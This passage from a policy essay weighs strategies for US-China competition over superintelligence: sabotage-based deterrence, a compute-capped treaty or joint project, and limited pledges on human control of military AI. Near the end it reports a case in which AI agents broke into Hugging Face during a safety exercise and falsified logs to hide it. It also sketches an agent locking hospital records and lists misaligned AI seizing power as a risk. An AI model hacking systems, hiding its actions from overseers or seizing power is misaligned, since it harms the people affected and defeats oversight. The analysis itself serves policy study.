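Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has tested the threshold by shutting down the power grid. Courts also enforce vague standards, such as "reasonable" care. Governments could clarify their positions through regular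 talks and, if talks failed, use a mild act of sabotage to show that the other side had gone too far.

A company that automates a little more of its research may not realise that it has passed the point Beijing finds intolerable, whereas a state that shuts down another country's power grid knows what it has done, and everyone can see the result. Mild, covert sabotage would be a poor warning, since engineers might take the damage for an ordinary fault. To make the warning clear, the saboteur would have to reveal what it had done, and might then face retaliation. Talks about particular activities, such as running thousands of automated AI researchers without supervision, are a better answer, but they would have to start well before anyone was close to that point.

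### What happens if the project survives

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in an earlier essay that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's analysis also describes two tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. As the analysis notes, this is a small sample, and players in a game may not act as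 governments would.

A delay could still be useful to the sabotaging state. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney argued that the danger comes from the gap between two countries' AI rather than from how advanced either is. If the American lead is about seven months, sabotage that delayed American labs by six months could remove most of it. By the same reasoning, stealing a model can work as sabotage, because it narrows the gap without destroying anything. But the United States could sabotage Chinese labs in return and restore its lead, and each side would then have to keep attacking to preserve the balance.

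Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its project, which is also what it would lose in an attack. If an attack had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, a state that went ahead would still have a 30 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence. It would lose nothing by trying unless the attack did some further harm.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that went ahead would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would leave less for research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, might steer it towards safer ones. If it refused inspections and fortified its data centres despite repeated warnings, its rivals would know that it was seeking dominance and could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting all this would seek superintelligence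 regardless of the consequences.

This reply removes some of MAIM's appeal. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. Disabling an AI project is denial. If sabotage only delays the project, deterring a state with everything to gain will also require the threat of punishment, which means attacks on its wider economy or armed forces. MIRI therefore thinks that MAIM would have to rely on the steps most likely to start a war. Denial might deter a cautious government that would rather not lose a huge investment, but it is less likely to deter one that thinks its survival is at stake.

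### Whether sabotage would start a war

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable project cannot be sure how that power will respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might not take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously. If both sides did take such threats seriously, the standoff could be worse. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Arnold describes how this could lead to an attack, since each side has a reason to strike first if it believes the other will strike once it sees a breakthrough coming.

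Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total power is the aggressor, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect international opinion to accept this view as the danger becomes clear. They argue that, in any case, rational states would be driven into conflict over superintelligence without cooperative measures, so an agreed series of limited steps is safer than improvising in a crisis.

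*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applies it to AGI. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) summarizes the paper as finding that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark points out that this creates a difficulty for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how much AI could change the world may also make leaders more willing to fight over it. The difficulty is greater for supporters of MAIM, whose strategy works only if leaders believe that superintelligence would bring dominance.

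According to the abstract reposted in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AI might strengthen the pressure to attack, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they do not know how large or how close the danger is.

The earlier example of preventive war shows how much the expected losses from war could matter. Two states disputed a prize worth 10 in total, and the declining state could expect 4 if it fought at once. Suppose they now split the prize evenly, so each share is worth 5, but the rival has a probability *p* of becoming dominant next year and taking everything from then on. If the declining state waits, it is sure of half of this year's prize, worth 0.5, but it keeps the rest of its share, worth 4.5 today, only if the rival does not become dominant. Waiting is therefore worth 5 − 4.5*p*,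 and fighting is better only if *p* is above about 22 per cent. If the state would lose 3 from war instead of 1, fighting is worth 2, and *p* has to be above about 67 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a leader would need to be much surer of the danger before attacking a nuclear power. An attack that only delayed the rival would be worth even less.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The country most tempted to attack might therefore not be one of the two that MAIM mainly concerns.

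Mazarr thinks an attack is unlikely because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries in biology, for example, will still have to be tested in trials, and new weapons will still have to be manufactured. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one side can gain complete dominance or the other has a clear reason to attack. He recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants societies to become better able to withstand AI-related harm, from cyberattacks to engineered diseases. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's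 AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes.

These proposals conflict with MAIM over what to do with data centres. Mazarr would harden, hide and disperse them so that no one could gain by attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave them exposed, because no one could stop a protected project from reaching superintelligence. If AI advances gradually, Mazarr's advice is safer, since it removes the temptation to strike and gives up little. But if recursive self-improvement could bring dominance within months, a hardened project is what a rival would fear most, and the rival might attack before the hardening was finished.

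### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope countries will grow richer from ordinary uses of AI and become less hostile to each other. Those countries might eventually allow a recursion to go ahead slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence could lead governments to an agreement on AI because it gives them a reason to accept inspections. A state that might lose a harmless data centre to a mistaken attack would benefit from showing what is inside. Deterrence would also help to enforce an agreement, since states could rely more on a rival's promise to halt development if they were able to detect a violation and disable the project.

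MIRI argues that this reasoning is circular. A government can credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line only if it can detect the crossing. If it needs inspections to do that, it cannot use the threat to obtain them. It could instead make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

Spies and satellites already reveal something about rival projects, and this partial knowledge may be enough to begin bargaining. But a state that fears sabotage will accept inspections only if it expects openness to protect its project better than secrecy. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre is harmless also learn where it is and how it works, and if relations worsen, their reports could help an attacker choose targets. As long as the most advanced AI requires data centres that are visible from space, secrecy is hard to maintain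 and inspections may be the better choice. If developers learn to train such systems across many small sites, secrecy will become easier.

Cold War history gives limited support to the idea that threats lead to agreements. Washington and Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when each could already destroy the other and could check compliance largely by satellite. Two AI powers would negotiate without either advantage. Deterrence could give them a motive to seek verified limits, but they would still have to work out how to verify them, possibly while sabotaging each other.

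MIRI would avoid some of these problems by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see than progress in automated research, and states would have more time to respond to a violation. But countries would have to give up, or at least postpone, many of the benefits of advanced AI. The threat of force would also have a different purpose, which would be to enforce an agreed halt rather than to maintain a standoff between states that were all still building. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an arrangement of this kind, an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

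## The case for a joint halt or a shared project

Several proposals, including Yudkowsky's moratorium, would have rivals jointly halt development of the most dangerous AI or build it only as a shared project. Supporters argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring dominance, as advocates of racing do, already has strong reasons not to race for it. This argument does not require showing that superintelligence is weak or far away.

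### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman take two premises from the people they disagree with. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. They do not argue that either premise is true, only that if both are, a state would have to survive three dangers in turn to win the race.

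In a race to superintelligence, the United States would first have to avoid a war with China. China might attack if it understood that an American project was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, none of them satisfactory. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have a lead it could use to work on safety. Better protection against spies would not help much either, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not keep up by stealing the American model.

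The winner would then have to control what it had built. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of its owner. Dominance requires a sudden leap in capability, which would make losing control more likely because engineers would have little time to develop controls, and controls that worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next.

Even a state that kept control of its system would face a third danger, a coup by the few people in command of it. They would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American victory meant to protect democracy might therefore destroy it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that constitutional checks could restrain people with that much power, especially after a rushed and secret project.

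The argument can persuade only people who accept both premises. Katzke and Futerman think most American policymakers want a general technological lead over China. They do not object to seeking such a lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence. They argue for a joint halt and do not show that a state should hold back alone. They accept that a government might risk a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it saw a 20 per cent chance that its rival would otherwise build superintelligence.

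Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant every premise of the case for leading, including that AGI would bring dominance and that some rival is racing or will. They then describe five ways in which AI could still cause a catastrophe:

- Misaligned AI could seize power.
- A small group could use obedient AI to seize power.
- A state could start a preventive war.
- A series of disruptions could overwhelm a society's institutions.
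- Competition could lead people to hand over decisions to AI, bit by bit, until they no longer had any real control.

Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first. The others require laws, treaties and changes in how institutions work, which take time however good the technology is.

Racing would also make safety research less useful. Tests can show developers that a model is becoming too capable for them to handle, but this does little good if competition prevents them from stopping. If a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaced it. This is a good reply to the claim that slowing AI would slow alignment research by as much.

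Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether AGI would bring dominance. A state might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's to dominate it, and theft or sabotage could keep the gap small. An intelligence explosion might open a large enough gap, but it would also make it less likely that any government controlled the result. They take no position on whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They think no one can be certain of that, since a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. This leaves open the harder case of a government that strongly suspects its rival will race regardless but is not certain.

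### What a halt would prohibit

Katzke and Futerman would limit a treaty to superintelligence projects and leave military drones and cyberweapons to separate agreements. One way to define such projects is by the computing power they use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a moratorium on this basis, borrowing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, provides a draft text with specific figures, which they describe as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

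Each member would promise not to build superintelligence, and to prevent anyone in its territory from building it or making material progress towards it. The main limits are on the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
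| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and under this treaty no one could train a new model with even a third as many. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models.

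The treaty would also require members to locate existing advanced AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and put any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were running old models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

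An H100 running at half its peak speed performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small company or university could therefore do a good deal without inspectors, but would need years to break the main prohibition.

These limits would soon stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years and 10²² in about eight and a half. Anyone could then train it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power required by a factor of about seven.

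The draft therefore restricts research as well, a step Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". Members would ban work that advances general AI or helps people evade the treaty's checks, but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and inspect medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods. This is more intrusive than the limits on chips, because governments would have to watch what scientists think about and discuss, as well as what they build.

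An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit other powerful states. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of these countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project.

Supporters of a halt disagree about how much enforcement it would need. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war might be enough, since no rational government would want to restart the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations. Their view seems safer for a treaty meant to last decades, because a later government may not share the fears of the one that signed.

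Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research. Once such a system exists, they write, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people use it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of this automation may already be visible in AI coding agents, which have become crucial to AI engineering. If they are right, a treaty negotiated now would need stricter rules than the 2025 draft, and rules on use would affect far more people than rules on training.

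### Building it together

A halt would leave open who should build superintelligence if doing so ever became safe. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose. Others would start a shared project without waiting for a halt.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) describes a project that several governments would sponsor and oversee. He focuses on a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would build AGI and then superintelligence. He hopes that no single country would control the result. A temporary monopoly could give the coalition time to slow down and work on alignment. MacAskill also posted the note as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, and presented it as closer to work in progress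 than to a finished proposal.

His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to own and run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* prefers it in some respects to the more familiar Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat shows that governments can jointly own a valuable and strategically important technology. But no member could have used a communications satellite to overpower the others, so Intelsat is weak evidence of whether governments would share a technology that might make one of them dominant.

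Members of the AGI project would have votes in proportion to their financial stakes. Suppose the United States held 55 per cent. If decisions required a simple majority, it could make every decision alone, and its partners would be little more than investors. If major decisions, such as whether to train a more powerful system, required two thirds, the United States would need the support of partners holding at least another 12 per cent. It could still block any proposal, because the other members would hold only 45 per cent. They could also block American proposals if those holding more than a third voted together. This rule would give the United States a reason to join without letting it direct the project alone.

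Votes would matter only if the people operating the system obeyed them. A country hosting the data centres could seize them, and staff with access to the model could copy it or give it secret instructions. The coalition would have to divide physical control as well as votes, for example by requiring operators from several countries to approve any major change. Otherwise, a few people could still turn the system against everyone else, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman see in a national project.

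A coalition of democracies would also leave out China. China would see its main rival and that rival's allies pooling resources to reach superintelligence first, which is close to what it would fear from an American project. The coalition could offer to share the benefits, but China would have no vote to enforce the promise. MacAskill's plan is therefore better at preventing one member from dominating the others than at ending the rivalry with China.

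A project that included China would address that problem, but governments have failed at something similar before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority and allowed no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted, rejected the plan. Rendall and colleagues think that plans for an AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles. China and the United States would probably both want a veto over how a joint system was used. Those vetoes would prevent either country from turning the system on the other through a lawful vote, but they would also let either one stop the project from acting in an emergency.

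Forethought argues that Intelsat is worth considering as a model if governments want a multilateral project, but does not claim that such a project is the right approach. A halt has a simpler purpose, and its members would need to agree on what superintelligence should do only if they later decided to build it.

### Who has asked for a halt

In 2023 hundreds of prominent researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not commit them to any policy. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

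The signatories asked for a prohibition until scientists agreed and the public approved, but they did not propose a particular treaty, set a limit on computing power, or name a body to decide when those conditions were met. Someone could sign the statement and still oppose a council run by Washington and Beijing or restrictions on research. The statement is good evidence that many people want superintelligence to wait, but weak evidence that they would accept the measures MIRI thinks a delay requires.

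### Private firms and third countries

A treaty between two governments would not by itself stop companies or other states, and the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The draft treaty would require governments to outlaw the prohibited work by their companies. Some executives might welcome a law that applies to all companies, because a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its competitors. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

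Other countries are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments would use that time to bring other states into the agreement by offering security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions if necessary. This plan seems feasible while so few companies can make advanced chips. It would become much less feasible if more countries learned to make these chips, or if better algorithms made the chips unnecessary.

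### The benefits that people would lose

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some of the benefits that supporters of racing promise, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that existing systems and narrow tools would still provide many benefits, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power or any other industry.

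That comparison depends on the risk from superintelligence, which is very uncertain. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor by studying its parts and past accidents, but no one has comparable data on superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The survey shows that many of them take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure how large the danger is. A halt would still be reasonable at a much lower probability, since extinction would also destroy every future benefit, but it becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts.

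### Whether a halt could end, or last

Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last decades. Before ending it, members might require not only a monitored project but also a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. World leaders could also insist on solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Anyone opposed to ending the halt could almost always find an unmet condition.

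A more basic difficulty is that the treaty would prohibit training more capable models, which supporters of racing argue alignment research needs. Scher and colleagues can answer that researchers still have plenty to do with existing models, which deceive users and produce forbidden material in response to cleverly phrased requests. Solving those easier problems would be progress, but it might not persuade anyone that the same methods would control a superintelligence. At some point members would have to allow an experiment with a more capable model without being sure that it was safe.

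Some proponents hope for a short pause in which early AGI systems would do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. A system weak enough to be safe might be unable to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it might already be dangerous.

The halt might also collapse before anyone wanted to end it. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve until developers can build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The research ban should delay this, though probably not forever. Since the treaty would let countries keep their chips, a state that broke it might also need little time to build the prohibited system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but they chose the milder version because governments are more likely to accept it. They foresee that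 leaders might have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### The power to enforce a halt

A body with the power to track every large group of chips, approve training runs and question researchers could become oppressive. Governments might use it to spy on critics or to keep computing power from their opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course more dangerous, because it could leave superintelligence controlled by between one and ten people. They would limit the enforcers through shared control, narrowly defined powers and public reporting.

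Their comparison is persuasive if the alternative is superintelligence in private hands, but less so if the alternative is milder regulation, such as licences and safety tests, which would give governments fewer powers. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because no regulator yet knows how to align advanced AI, so the disagreement is about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

A separate complaint from smaller countries is that they would give up the right to develop advanced AI on their own while two superpowers controlled the council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, yet 191 parties joined it, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The AI treaty offers a similar bargain.

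### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

A halt would need both the United States and China, and neither government has shown any interest in one. In September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew, Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The attack in *China Daily* on Amodei's pacing plan suggests how Beijing might receive a plan written by Americans, though it was not a rejection of a halt that would bind both countries equally.

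The draft treaty could disappoint both the United States and China. The paper proposing it lists the loss of America's technological lead among the costs. China might object that people could still use existing models, the best of which are American, while Chinese companies could no longer train their own to match them. If Salib is right that China will not accept permanent second place, the treaty would have to let China use the leading models or require everyone to retire them.

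Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but think it could appear if leaders understood the danger. MacAskill wants a shared project worked out in advance, in case an event suddenly changes political opinion. A crisis could have that effect, but it could also convince each government that the other was about to win, leading both to race harder.

In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add restrictions as support grew. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, and that one country could start by publishing what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do this without trusting Moscow, because Americans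 were safer if Soviet officers could not fire their missiles without orders.

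## The case for limited rules between Washington and Beijing

The United States told Soviet officials about permissive action links, which guard against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, without giving up any missiles. Supporters of limited rules seek similar arrangements for AI that Washington and Beijing could keep while continuing to build more capable systems. The two governments would warn each other about accidents, agree on what their terms mean, and keep people in command of the most dangerous military decisions.

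### Rules that leave the competition alone

The best argument for limited rules is that they don't weaken either side's position in the competition. A cap on training would hurt whichever country was about to build something larger, so each government would push for a cap that hurt the other more. But a promise to call the other government after an accident wouldn't change who is ahead. If American labs had a seven-month lead, they would keep it.

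Rules also require less trust when a state gives up little by following them. In the earlier stag hunt, a state needed some trust in its rival because it would lose out by holding back alone. If a state loses nothing by following a rule alone, any chance that its rival will reciprocate is enough to justify following it.

The Cold War offers some precedents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war. Both were still enlarging their arsenals, which shows that rivals can make such agreements during an arms race, though it is hard to say how many wars the agreements prevented.

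Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closest to making this argument for the Trump administration. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that a rule requiring people to take part in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

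The case is stronger for some rules than for others. A warning takes a few officials' time. Keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons is little disadvantage if enough of them would survive a first strike, because the leader can wait before deciding. But keeping people in charge of a fast conventional battle could be a serious disadvantage if the enemy's machines decide faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries. If that works, keeping humans in command is a real concession, and each side will want to know that the other is making it too.

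### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest commitment so far concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, and neither renounced it after Washington tightened its chip controls again a little over two weeks later. This supports the claim that such a rule can coexist with open rivalry.

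The United States, Britain and France had already gone further. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

The word "informing" in the 2022 promise would require people to take part in producing a warning of attack, as well as in deciding how to respond. Suppose a warning system that relies on AI reports 200 incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human being has made the decision, as the Biden-Xi statement requires. But the president could not have checked the report in ten minutes, and it may have been wrong. China has not accepted the 2022 promise's broader wording in its statements with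 the United States.

These are all political statements. A later leader could abandon them without breaking a treaty, and no inspector checks whether governments are keeping them. They are still worth having if each government already wants to keep the decision in human hands, because they slightly reduce a leader's reason to consider automating it for fear that the rival has done so.

### From Beijing to Washington

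American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks then lapsed. Two years later, when Trump visited Beijing, he and Xi agreed to restart them. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China had confirmed there would be a formal dialogue on governing AI.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that trade negotiators now coordinate most of the two sides' work on AI, whereas diplomacy and scientific exchange shaped the 2024 round. Trade negotiators meet often, so AI is less likely to drop off the agenda. But they are an odd choice for discussing military command, and because they also bargain over chips and tariffs, one side could withhold cooperation on safety to gain something elsewhere.

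At the May summit, both governments announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" without agreeing on what the phrase meant. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared their accounts and found that Washington was promoting business deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. She called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity gives both leaders something to announce at a summit, but it can be dangerous in a crisis.

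The talks resumed in September 2026. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". American chip controls guard against China, so Xi's idea of cooperation includes concessions that Washington does not intend to make.

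The visit produced two modest agreements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". China published nearly the same text a day later, but with "AI" in place of "SI", as quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

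The difference does no harm while both terms mean AI in general, but it could cause trouble if the two governments discussed limits on superintelligence in the stricter sense. The Americans would have no separate word for it, so a promise about "SI" could cover everything from a chatbot to a system that could defeat an army. Agreeing on definitions would be dull work, but it would not require either side to give up computing power.

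On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the next round of talks to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Exchanging test methods is a little riskier than exchanging warnings, because a good test of whether a model can break into a power station may teach the other side something about how to do it. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing how they run tests but not the hardest questions or the results.

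### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

The Chinese account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The state news agency presents this as Xi's own remark and does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them. Xi had said almost the same thing in Washington two months earlier, so the remark is not evidence that the leaders agreed on anything new in Shenzhen.

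There is no joint text to compare with either version. VOA, the US state broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The United States had not published its own account by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

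The two accounts are compatible, since a promise to keep all AI under human control would include military AI. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described and preferred not to write it down, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. For now, the evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is one American official's report of a conversation, while both governments published the narrower Biden-Xi statement.

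### What "major" and "involved" leave open

In one interview, Bessent described the rule in three ways that would permit very different things. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and that no one should launch a major operation without a human involved.

| What happens | People involved in any decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major launch without a person |
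|---|---|---|---|
| An air-defence battery fires at a missile without waiting for an order | Probably broken | Kept, unless this counts as major | Kept |
| A general orders an offensive, and drones then choose their own targets for three days | Broken | Unclear | Kept |
| An AI system shuts down a city's electricity without an order | Broken | Broken | Broken, if a cyberattack counts as an operation |

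The strictest rule on human control of weapons would probably forbid automated defences that armed forces already use, because a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile. The loosest would let a commander start a war and leave the rest to machines. A rule that governments intend to keep is likely to fall between the two, but neither Washington nor Beijing has said where.

"Major" could refer to the size of an action or to its consequences. Sinking one patrol boat near Taiwan would be a small action, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. A thousand minor network intrusions could together do as much damage as an air raid, but a rule that considered each one separately would not require approval for any of them. A definition based on consequences would be safer, but a commander would have to predict them before knowing whether the rule applied.

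"Involved" is no clearer, since it could mean a person in the loop, a person on the loop, or a commander who only sets limits in advance. Even the officer with 20 seconds per target would count as involved. Liao worries about this case in particular because he thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions people must make.

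A short list of specific commitments might work better than a general adjective. The two governments could agree, for example, that a named commander must order any attack on the other's territory, satellites or nuclear command network. The list would omit a great deal, but each side would know what the other had promised. Liao adds that researchers have produced few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants more "before paying a terrible price". Without them, negotiators would have to guess what to put on the list.

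### How a warning would have to travel

The incident channel is easier to judge than the military pledge because one can test it against a single accident. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

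Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, so accidents involving AI agents have already crossed borders. An American company's agent could also break into a hospital network in Wuhan while looking for data it needs to finish a task, and lock the patient records.

Someone must first detect what has happened. The hospital will probably notice at once that its records are locked, but the intrusion will look like the work of criminals or a foreign intelligence service. Only the American company can recognise its own agent, and only if its logs are accurate. If the roles were reversed and the agent ran on a Chinese model that anyone can download, perhaps no one in China could recognise it, because the company that released the model would not know who was running it or where.

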